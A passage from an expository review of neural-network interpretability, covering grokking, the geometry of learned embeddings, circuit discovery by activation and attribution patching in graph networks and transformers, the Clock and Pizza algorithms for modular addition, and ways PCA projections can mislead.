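The stages can overlap. Hwang and Park note that the geometry sometimes begins to form near the end of symmetry acquisition, but usually becomes visible only once the number of dimensions has fallen far enough.

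To measure violations of a rule, they compare two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ that the rule says should agree, such as the network's predictions for 2 + 7 and 7 + 2:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}\Big)$$

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For graphs, they take a node B on the shortest path from A to C, combine the predicted distances from A to B and from B to C, and compare the result with the predicted distance from A to C (using only one of the two sums). For comparisons, they use the log-odds $\ell$, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "greater" to that of "less", and check whether $\ell_{ac} = \ell_{ab} + \ell_{bc}$.

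For each task, 20 networks were trained and the violations were recorded at various points in training. Networks had perfect test accuracy below a certain level of violation but not above it, although the boundary wasn't completely sharp.

The relationship between symmetry and generalisation is partly built in, because a network that gives correct, confident answers to every question automatically obeys the rules. The plots also mark whether a network had generalised by the time of each measurement, so they show that the two occur together, but not that symmetry comes first.

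The comparison measure, called transitivity, is also stricter than its name suggests. Suppose the network's log-odds are 2 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. All three are positive, so the network's ranking is transitive, but the measure records a violation because 2 + 3 isn't 1. If the log-odds always add up, we can give each person a score $s$ such that $\ell_{ab} = s_a - s_b$, which places everyone on a number line. In this task, then, symmetry acquisition means that the network's answers have come to follow an ordered line, which becomes visible in the embeddings later.

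Hwang and Park's proofs that symmetry leads to these shapes assume much of the result. For comparisons, the proof assumes that the items already lie on a line, each next to its correct neighbour. For modular addition, it assumes that the numbers lie on a closed one-dimensional curve with the structure of a group, which can only be a circle.

Hwang and Park also tested whether generalisation requires weight decay, which keeps weights small. A two-layer network without attention, trained on 80% of the pairs with no weight decay, reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition. Weight decay is therefore not always needed, though training on 80% of the pairs is an easy setting. They discuss only this network's accuracy, so it is unclear whether its embeddings ever formed a circle.

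### Imposing symmetry or geometry

If symmetry drives generalisation, rewarding it should make networks generalise sooner. Hwang and Park added the violation measures to the training loss, so that breaking a rule raised the loss. In other runs they added terms that favour embeddings with few dimensions, low entropy or smooth variation.

The symmetry terms shortened training on all three kinds of task, and by more than the geometric terms did. Hwang and Park quantify the gain only for the network without weight decay, where it was up to a hundredfold. For the other settings, they show only curves.

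The comparison unfairly favours the symmetry terms. Once a network has memorised its training pairs, its answers to them already agree, so a symmetry term can work only through held-out pairs. If 2 + 7 is in training and 7 + 2 isn't, the term in effect supplies the missing answer. The experiment shows that learning the rules is enough for generalisation, but networks may generalise in another way under ordinary training. The geometric terms don't require a circle or a grid. Hwang and Park didn't impose parallelograms either, so we can infer little about them from the geometric terms' smaller effect.

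A different way of reducing dimensions had much larger effects. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) penalised the variance of the hidden states outside their top principal components. On addition modulo 97, this cut the time to generalise from about 362,000 steps to 6,900 in a plain feed-forward network, and from 66,000 to 33,000 in a transformer. Leaving 16 to 64 components unpenalised worked well, while leaving 8 or fewer made generalisation slower and less predictable. The penalty may not work only by reducing dimensions, since a network can also lower it by shrinking all its hidden states.

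Kazanskii measured the number of dimensions in use by

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \mu_i)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5, as in the four-number PCA example, give 1.2 dimensions. In every run, this quantity fell to half its starting value in the deepest hidden layer before the network generalised. But in ordinary feed-forward networks, the fall came at 15,000 to 25,000 steps and generalisation only at 250,000 to 500,000. Halving the dimensions therefore isn't enough to make a network generalise.

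### Which comes first?

Other measurements conflict on the order of events. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used the last hidden layer of a transformer to compare the distance between groups of inputs with different answers to the spread within each group. In all eight runs, this ratio reached 2.5 times its baseline before test accuracy passed 95%, on average 950 steps earlier. But the ratio's threshold comes early in its rise, while 95% is late in the rise of accuracy, so accuracy may already have been rising when the ratio reached its threshold.

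In a single run on combining permutations, the ratio passed the threshold at step 5,400 and the network generalised at step 20,200. However, the overall size of the weights also gave an early signal in this run, at step 7,600, though its signal had come too late in all eight arithmetic runs. The long lead on permutations is therefore not specific to geometry.

Tang and colleagues searched the embeddings for loops without projecting them. They joined all points within a set distance of each other, gradually increased that distance, and recorded how long each loop lasted before it filled in. One long-lasting loop stood out as the networks generalised. When they scrambled 20% or more of the training answers, the transformer failed to generalise and the link between loops and accuracy largely disappeared. In the transformers that generalised, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the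 shape of the embeddings did. In feed-forward networks, both changed at about the same time.

| Study | What changes | When, relative to test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | Number of dimensions in the deepest hidden layer | Long before |
| Golwala | Separation of answers in the last hidden layer | About 950 steps before |
| Liu and colleagues | Circle in the PCA plot of the embeddings | At the same time |
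| Tang and colleagues, feed-forward network | Shape of the embeddings | At the same time |
| Tang and colleagues, transformer | Shape of the embeddings | About 1,000 steps after |
| Hwang and Park | Regular shape in the PCA plot of the embeddings | Usually after |

The early signals all come from hidden layers close to the output, while the embeddings change visibly at the same time as accuracy or later. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different parts of the network and set different thresholds.

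### Order before a plot shows it

Liu et al. and Hwang and Park can both be right if useful order first develops in directions with little variance. Suppose the numbers lie on a line in one of 128 directions and are randomly scattered in the other 127, with the same variance in every direction. The line accounts for only 0.8% of the variance, so a PCA plot would probably miss it, but a decoder that uses only that direction would still add correctly. Weight decay could then shrink the unused directions until the line dominated the plot.

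In Tang and colleagues' transformers, the embeddings lagged accuracy by about 1,000 steps. This roughly matches the speed of weight decay, which alone halves the variance in an unused direction about every 1,150 steps with their settings. But their feed-forward networks had the same settings and no lag, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues' results on a transformer support the idea. The effective number of dimensions in its embeddings rose until the network generalised and then fell sharply, much as in Hwang and Park's third stage. They also took embeddings from different points in training and kept only a few directions. Accuracy was higher when they kept the main directions of the final embeddings than when they kept the directions with the most variance at that point in training. Some useful directions therefore existed before they had enough variance to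 appear among the top principal components.

They also report that part of the final pattern is visible when the untrained embeddings are projected onto the final directions. This is weaker evidence, because those directions were chosen to fit the trained embeddings. If the trained embeddings still contain traces of the untrained ones, the same directions will show some of the pattern in the untrained embeddings too, even if those were random.

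*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) compares embeddings across all dimensions instead of in a projection. Its table of similarities shows diagonal bands, which means that the similarity between two numbers' embeddings depends on the difference between the numbers. The bands started to appear once training accuracy had peaked, at 300 epochs (passes through the training data), and "long before grokking occurs". But the paper also links them to the rise in test accuracy, so they may mark the start of generalisation rather than precede it. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) likewise describes circles as forming gradually after memorisation.

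In Liu and colleagues' simple network, order brings about generalisation, because a decoder that receives identical inputs must give identical answers. For transformers, the evidence is less direct. Order often appears in a PCA plot too late to be the cause, but order in the directions that the network uses may well appear before accuracy rises. A stronger test would be to disrupt that earlier order just before accuracy rises and check whether the rise still happens.

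### Training losses that produce order

Some training losses lead to ordered embeddings much more reliably. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, changed how a network turns its last hidden vector $x$ into probabilities. The usual method, cross-entropy loss, scores each answer by the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector $w_i$. Harmonic loss uses the distance between them:

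$$p_i = \frac{1/d_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}, \qquad d_i = \lVert w_i - x \rVert$$

With $n = 1$, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. An answer's probability reaches 1 when $x$ reaches $w_i$, whereas with dot products the network has to keep increasing the scores without limit to approach 1.

On addition modulo 31, feed-forward networks trained with harmonic loss formed clean circles in almost all runs and generalised with little delay. With cross-entropy, they often failed to generalise without weight decay. With strong weight decay they generalised, but late, and their first two components showed a circle but left much of the variance unexplained. The difference was smaller for transformers, which formed circles about equally often with either loss. On a task of completing parallelograms on a 5 by 5 grid, two components captured all the variance in the harmonic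 networks' embeddings, and these networks generalised almost immediately.

Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, replaced the straight-line distance in this formula with other distances, such as one based on the angle between the vectors, and tested them on images and text. They treat a high share of variance in the first two components as a sign of interpretable structure, but ordered structure can also have a low share. In modular addition, if the numbers formed five equally large circles, each in its own pair of dimensions, any two components would hold only 20% of the variance. Hwang and Park found circles in successive pairs of components, and more than one algorithm can use circles.

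Experiments with harmonic loss don't isolate the effect of order, because the loss changes both the embeddings and the way the network produces its answers. Baek and colleagues trained two versions of the language model GPT-2, one with harmonic loss, and checked whether word pairs such as jump/jumped and fasten/fastened form parallelograms in the first two components. The harmonic version formed better parallelograms for all twelve kinds of word pair they tested, but it predicted new text only marginally better, with a loss of 3.146 against 3.159.

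## What does taking the network apart add to the pictures?

Removing whole directions or layers, as Mirjanić et al. and Gatmiry et al. did, shows that a network depends on them but not what it computes with them. To learn what it computes, researchers intervene on single connections and look for a circuit, a small set of network parts that is enough to produce a behaviour and without which the behaviour fails.

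### Swapping one value at a time

Most searches for circuits build on activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as three runs of the network. The first run uses an ordinary input, and the researcher records every internal value. The second uses a corrupted input, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's value with its value from the other run.

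Replacing a component's value in an ordinary run with its value from a corrupted run tests whether the network needs that component. The reverse swap tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. In a shortest-path network, for example, the corrupted input could be the same map with every road length set to zero. Swapping the value on a connection that carries road lengths would change the predicted distances, while swapping the value on an idle connection would change nothing.

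This takes a separate run for every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects together. If $e$ is the value on a connection and $L$ is a measure of the network's output, then

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

with the slope taken at the ordinary value $e_{\text{clean}}$. The estimate assumes that $L$ keeps changing at this rate all the way to the corrupted value. Two runs supply the values, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find its corrections, supplies all the slopes.

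Take a made-up network with three connections and the output

$$L = 2a + \max(0,\, b-1) + \max(0,\, c-1)$$

| Connection | Ordinary value | Corrupted value | True change in $L$ | Slope | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| $c$ | 0 | 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for $a$, whose effect is linear. It is twice the true change for $b$, because the output stops falling once $b$ drops below 1. It misses the effect of $c$, because the slope is zero at the ordinary value. A common refinement averages the slope over many steps between the two inputs. The average slope is 1/2 for $b$ and 2/3 for $c$, which gives the correct changes of −1 and +2.

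Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true effects in a small language model ($R^2 = 0.27$). Even so, on two of three tasks, their method was better at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than a slower method that patches connections one by one.

Scoring connections separately can also miss connections that matter only in combination. Suppose a network takes the minimum of two stored distances, both 0.60. Replacing either one with its corrupted value of 1,000 leaves the minimum at 0.60, so both connections score zero, but replacing both raises it to 1,000. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the effect of one connection can depend on another that enters the same component.

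### Ten connections out of 18,240

In *MINAR*, He and colleagues adapt these methods to graph networks. Because a graph network uses the same connection at every node, they average each connection's score over nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel. They then build a circuit by adding complete paths from input to output, starting from the highest scores, so that it can run as a network on its own.

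They first applied this to a network with a built-in minimum, trained on two rounds of Bellman-Ford. Its training graphs had at most 6 nodes, while its 300 test graphs had up to 200. To make the corrupted inputs, they set all the road lengths to zero and swapped the starting values, so that the start node had 1,000, which stands for infinity, and every other node had 0. Ten of the network's 18,240 connections were enough.

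| What runs | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.0578 |
| The ten connections alone | 0.0545 |
| Everything except the ten | 21,870.68 |

The loss sums the relative errors of the nodes within two steps of the start and averages that sum over graphs. It divides by the predicted distance, so the last figure is enormous probably because predictions fell close to zero. Its exact size matters little, but the network clearly can't find distances without these ten connections.

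This circuit is small enough to read as arithmetic. In each of the two layers, two weights bring in a neighbour's distance and the length of the road, and a third passes on their sum. The network then takes the minimum over all neighbours, and two more weights pass on the result. Apart from some rescaling, this is the Bellman-Ford update.

The ten connections were fairly easy to find. Training penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and ranking the connections by the size of their weights also found the same ten. An earlier proof had predicted the number too. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the method finds a small circuit where one exists. In four more networks with different starting weights, He and colleagues found circuits that did the same calculation with different neurons.

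### Why sparse training leads to Bellman-Ford

The prediction comes from Nerem and colleagues, in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. For a network with $L$ layers that learns $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, and whose message and update networks have $m$ layers each, they proved that the smallest possible number of non-zero weights is

$$mL + mK + K$$

Each update network needs at least one weight in each of its $m$ layers, or $mL$ in total. In $K$ of the network's layers, the message network also needs one weight per layer, plus an extra one in its first layer because it takes both a distance and a road length as input. When $m$, $L$ and $K$ are all 2, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

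Their theorem concerns a loss equal to the average error plus a penalty of $\eta$ for every non-zero weight. A network that runs Bellman-Ford with ten non-zero weights has no error, so its loss is $10\eta$. An eleventh would add another $\eta$, and a network with fewer than ten makes an error on some training graph large enough to outweigh the smaller penalty. A network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore have exactly ten non-zero weights, arranged to add and take minima.

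The training graphs then determine the values of those weights. Nerem and colleagues illustrate this with a one-layer network that has only five adjustable numbers:

$$h_v = \text{ReLU}\Big(w \min_{u \in N(v)} \text{ReLU}\big(p\, x_u + q\, x_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is a neighbour's distance and $x_{uv}$ the length of the road. Suppose the numbers inside the ReLUs stay positive. The network then carries out one exact round of Bellman-Ford if

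$$wp = 1, \qquad wq = 1, \qquad wb + c = 0$$

Training on eight paths of one or two roads is enough to force these three conditions, up to a small error. The conditions don't depend on the size of the graph, because every node uses the same formula and a minimum works for any number of neighbours. Weights that are right on a two-road path are therefore right on a graph with thousands of nodes. In the full theorem, a network that comes close to the lowest possible loss has a proportionally small relative error on every graph whose road lengths add up to less than the stand-in for infinity.

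The theorem describes networks that reach a nearly minimal loss, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them. Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of non-zero weights, so Nerem and colleagues used the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They tested two-round networks in a single pass and in three successive passes, which cover six rounds.

| Test error | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, penalty |
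|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes | 0.0202 | 0.0036 | 0.0617 | 0.0022 |
| 500 nodes | 0.0242 | 0.0036 | 0.0881 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 nodes | 0.0183 | 0.0035 | 0.0951 | 0.0041 |

Graph size makes little difference to either network in a single pass, presumably because both have the built-in minimum. The penalty matters most when the network runs repeatedly, because without it errors build up from one pass to the next.

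### The circuit shrinks after the network generalises

The network that He and colleagues studied was already accurate on large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten connections of its final circuit didn't work on their own until about epoch 3,000. In between, the smallest working circuits they extracted kept shrinking.

| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
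|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| 3,000 | 10 | close to its final value of 0.0545 |

At epoch 1,000, then, the extra connections were still part of the calculation, not unused weights around a finished ten-connection circuit. The penalty later concentrated the calculation in fewer neurons. Unlike in grokking, the network generalised early and only simplified later, much as visible order followed accuracy in Hwang and Park's networks. Test error hardly changed during the simplification, so it didn't show that the network was reorganising.

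An earlier version of the experiment left out the rule that each node counts as its own neighbour. The network then had to compare a node's current distance $y$ with the best offer $x$ from its neighbours, and its 17-connection circuit contained a learned minimum:

$$\min(x, y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

With $x$ = 0.70 and $y$ = 0.60, this gives 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The learned weights on $x$ and $y$ were 0.5905 and −0.6102. Because their magnitudes differ, the comparison is slightly off unless the two distances are stored on slightly different scales. Mirjanić and colleagues had to infer from wrong answers that close comparisons caused trouble, whereas here the weights show a possible cause. This network's final circuit worked on its own only from around epoch 18,000.

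### A shortcut that the test graphs missed

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once: finding distances and deciding which nodes can be reached from the start within two steps. Each node received a separate marker for the second task, 1 for the start and 0 for the others, so the network could have run a separate breadth-first search for that task. On the large test graphs, it answered every reachability question correctly.

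Its circuit had 11 of 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the one for shortest paths. The reachability score came from a single line of arithmetic:

$$\text{score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,z$$

where $z$ is the network's internal value for the shortest-path distance. A positive score means "reachable". The network had learned to call a node reachable if its distance was below a threshold, which works as long as unreachable nodes keep a distance near 1,000 and reachable ones stay small.

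The score changes sign at $z$ = 9.04. The scale of $z$ may differ from that of the road lengths, but long enough roads should still put reachable towns beyond the threshold. Multiplying all the road lengths by the same factor never changes which towns the start can reach, yet it could change this network's answers. He and colleagues report no such test. They tested size generalisation, using graphs much larger than the training graphs, but larger graphs alone don't separate the two rules because the weakness concerns out-of-range values.

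A PCA plot would be unlikely to reveal the shortcut. In any network that solves both tasks, unreachable nodes have large distances, so distance and reachability would line up in the plot whether or not the network used distance to decide reachability. The circuit shows that it did. Alone, the circuit answered 98.3% of the reachability questions correctly, so other connections must supply the rest. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy to 82%, the score the network would get by calling every node reachable.

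### Shared parts across seven tasks

In a harder case, one processor with 99,712 connections learned seven graph algorithms. It trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes.

| Task | Accuracy on 16 nodes | Accuracy on 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim's algorithm (minimum spanning trees) | 81.2% | 48.2% |
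| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits the graph) | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) | 78.7% | 88.2% |

He and colleagues extracted a circuit for each task, containing less than 1% of the network's connections, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. The circuits for Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim, which all use road lengths, shared many connections. So did the circuits for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The textbook methods for finding articulation points and bridges are based on depth-first search. This overlap could help explain why training on related algorithms together sometimes improves performance on both, although the researchers didn't compare this network with networks trained on single tasks.

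The second group of overlaps is harder to interpret because He and colleagues corrupted the inputs by setting their values to zero while leaving the graph unchanged. Articulation points and bridges depend only on the graph, so on those two tasks the corruption removed only the nodes' position labels. Some of the shared connections may be the ones that read those labels. He and colleagues acknowledge that changing the graph's structure might suit these tasks better.

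The circuits also come from 16-node graphs, so they don't explain why accuracy on depth-first search drops to 36% on 80-node graphs. They describe what the network does, including its mistakes, and a network this inaccurate doesn't contain a complete textbook algorithm.

### From transformers to short programs

A circuit in a graph network applies to graphs of any size, because all nodes use the same neurons. Circuits in transformers are usually specific to certain positions in an input of a particular length. Huang and colleagues, who extracted the sorting program described earlier, avoid this limitation by looking for programs whose operations apply to every position.

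The whole transformer is first translated into a program with a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a four-layer transformer became a program of 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer transformer became one of 56 lines. Pruning cut both programs to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and choose the symbol with the largest share. For the string *abac*, the shares are 0.5 for *a* and 0.25 each for *b* and *c*. Shares can be calculated for a string of any length, which explains why the transformers kept working on longer inputs.

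Huang and colleagues reduced some transformers to short programs, and all of these had succeeded on longer inputs. At least one transformer succeeded on longer inputs in eight of eleven algorithmic tasks. On the algorithmic tasks, they could reduce every successful transformer they examined and none of those that failed. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by fixed rules, they reduced 9 of the 14 successful transformers and none of the 3 others.

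The link is weaker than these counts suggest. A program had to match the transformer's answers on inputs of up to 150 symbols, three times the training length. A transformer that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers that no short program would reproduce. When Huang and colleagues compared answers only at the training lengths, three of six such transformers yielded programs. Repeating the training from other starting weights also produced exceptions. On one task, two transformers yielded programs although neither handled longer inputs, and on another, three of ten handled longer inputs but yielded no programs. The translation also requires replacing a rescaling step inside the transformer with a fixed linear one, and the five formal-language failures all relied on the original step.

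Comparing networks' programs can reveal similarities that aren't visible in their circuits. Ten transformers trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different circuits among them after pruning, but all ten gave the same program.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The same problem appears in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving D after A B C D … A B C. Circuits found with rare words differed from those found with common words, but repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A difference between two circuits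 is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different methods, and a single circuit is only one of several that may perform the task.

How well a circuit appears to work depends on the test. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of any selected component than when it kept only the connections that the search selected. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) likewise found that a well-known language-model circuit scored very differently depending on how the experimenter disabled the rest of the network. Which circuit is found can also depend on whether a value is replaced with zero, an average or the value from another input.

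When a small transformer is built around a known circuit, researchers can check directly whether a method finds that circuit. Tan and colleagues tested several methods on 16 such transformers, letting each method choose no more connections than the true circuit has. In the median case, attribution patching recovered 59% of the true connections, and 60% of the connections it chose were correct. For ordinary transformers, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit. Formal verification can prove that a circuit agrees with its network for every input in a given range, but so far only for small models.

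## When does a low-dimensional picture mislead?

Drawing a projection is much quicker than finding a circuit, so researchers often have only the projection. It can mislead because they fitted it to familiar inputs, because several algorithms would produce the same shape, because PCA produces certain shapes from almost any data, or because the computation depends on something that PCA leaves out.

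### Projections fitted to familiar inputs

PCA computes its directions from a particular set of inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such directions still describe a network when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most 10 open at once. Each network had to predict the kind of the next closing bracket. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]".

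The networks were perfectly accurate on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and almost perfectly accurate on strings with new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were about 75% accurate.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the matching bracket. They collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, used singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) to find the directions that held most of the variation, and discarded the rest. If the discarded directions don't matter, the simplified network should make the same predictions as the original.

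With only four directions left, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. They differed considerably on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. With eight directions, the simplified network failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster had a similar effect.

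The top directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and these are often enough for familiar strings. Finer features can get lost. Suppose the training strings go no deeper than 10, and one coordinate of the keys is 0 up to that depth and grows beyond it. This coordinate has no variance in the training strings, so any method that ranks directions by variance will discard it first, even if the network uses it for deeper strings.

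The problem also appeared in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original network was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest drop came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. With one head reduced to 16 of its 64 directions, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Agreement did not visibly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

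Friedman and colleagues say that fitting the projection to a wider range of inputs might help, but a feature that matters only in rare cases could still have too little variance to be included in the projection. The researcher also has to know in advance which inputs to add.

Simplified networks can also do better than the originals. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that doesn't depend on any data, accuracy on deeply nested strings rose slightly. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on those strings.

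### Two algorithms for one circle

On the circles that networks often form for modular addition, the number $a$ has the embedding

$$E_a = \big(\cos(wa),\ \sin(wa)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The addition is modulo $p$, and the whole number $k$ sets the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the circle is a clock face on which each number is 30° past the one before, and adding a number is a rotation. For 9 + 5, a turn of 150° from 270° ends at 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

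The embeddings contain coordinates, not angles, so the network needs a way to add angles using coordinates. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two methods. The Clock, which earlier researchers had found, multiplies coordinates:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

The number 9 sits at (0, −1) and 5 at (−0.87, 0.50). The formulas give (0.50, 0.87), which is the position of 2.

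The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2, so the answer is again 2. The doubling is necessary because 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each sum's line look like slices of pizza.

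A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, but at 30° they are 0.37 and 0.50. The Clock, by contrast, has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do.

The two methods give each possible answer $c$ a different score:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

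The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 both have their midpoint at the centre, so their midpoints on this circle don't distinguish them, although the answers are 0 and 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$.

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, and the embeddings of both formed almost perfect circles. The first had a constant attention pattern, and its score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. It rated 0.17 on a scale from 0 (complete dependence on distance) to 1 (no dependence). The second had ordinary attention, resembled the Clock and rated 0.85. When the researchers kept only one circle of the first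 network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

A visible circle may also contribute little to the network's answers. The Pizza network had six circles. Using only three of them gave 99.7% accuracy, while using only the other three gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the weaker three helped early in training and are left over from then.

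Not all networks that learn modular addition form circles. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The shapes formed by the rest included straight lines and more complicated curves.

### The case for a shared geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same algorithm. They looked at the values that enter the first layer of neurons after attention, and grouped the neurons by the circle they respond to. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs on that circle, each neuron receives roughly

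$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi') $$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are two learned shifts. When the shifts are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. Every neuron in the group then receives a weighted sum of these two numbers, so together their inputs form a flat disc.

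PCA on Zhong and colleagues' own networks supports this. In both, the first two components held more than 99% of the variance and showed the same disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the distribution of learned shifts was also nearly the same under constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method in both networks. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together determine the right one. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

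Even if this is right, a plot of the embeddings doesn't reveal the next stage of the computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed. In those networks, four components of the first layer each accounted for about 25% of the variance, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring. They treat the two shapes as one family, counting the disc as a flattened torus. But circular embeddings can evidently lead to either shape, and only a plot of the next layer shows which.

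Networks that share a disc may also use it differently in their later layers. Zhong and colleagues' two networks still differed in how strongly their scores depended on the distance between the inputs. Even networks of the same design can learn different algorithms, as Gatmiry and colleagues' sorters did.

### Arches without learning

PCA can also turn simple ordered data into a striking shape. Suppose a network represents the numbers 0 to 3 by switching on one more unit each time: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA places them as follows:

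| Number | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The first two principal components hold 88% of the variance, and the points for 0, 1, 2 and 3 form an arch when plotted on them. The arch appears only because each step from one number to the next goes in a new direction. A reader might mistake it for evidence that the network has a special feature for extreme numbers, because the second component separates 0 and 3 from 1 and 2. The arch does show that the points don't lie on a straight line, since PCA can't bend one, but its regular shape means little.

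Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in votes from the 2005 US House of Representatives, using a method related to PCA that tries to preserve distances. It also describes an ecological survey of Belgium in which position along the horseshoe closely followed altitude. So the order of points along such a curve can reflect a real variable even when the bend has no meaning.

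Random movement produces similar curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes many random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. They proved that component $k$ holds a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components, or 83% in total. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Since $\cos 2s = 2\cos^2 s - 1$, plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola. The walk has no goal, yet the picture shows a smooth, purposeful-looking curve.

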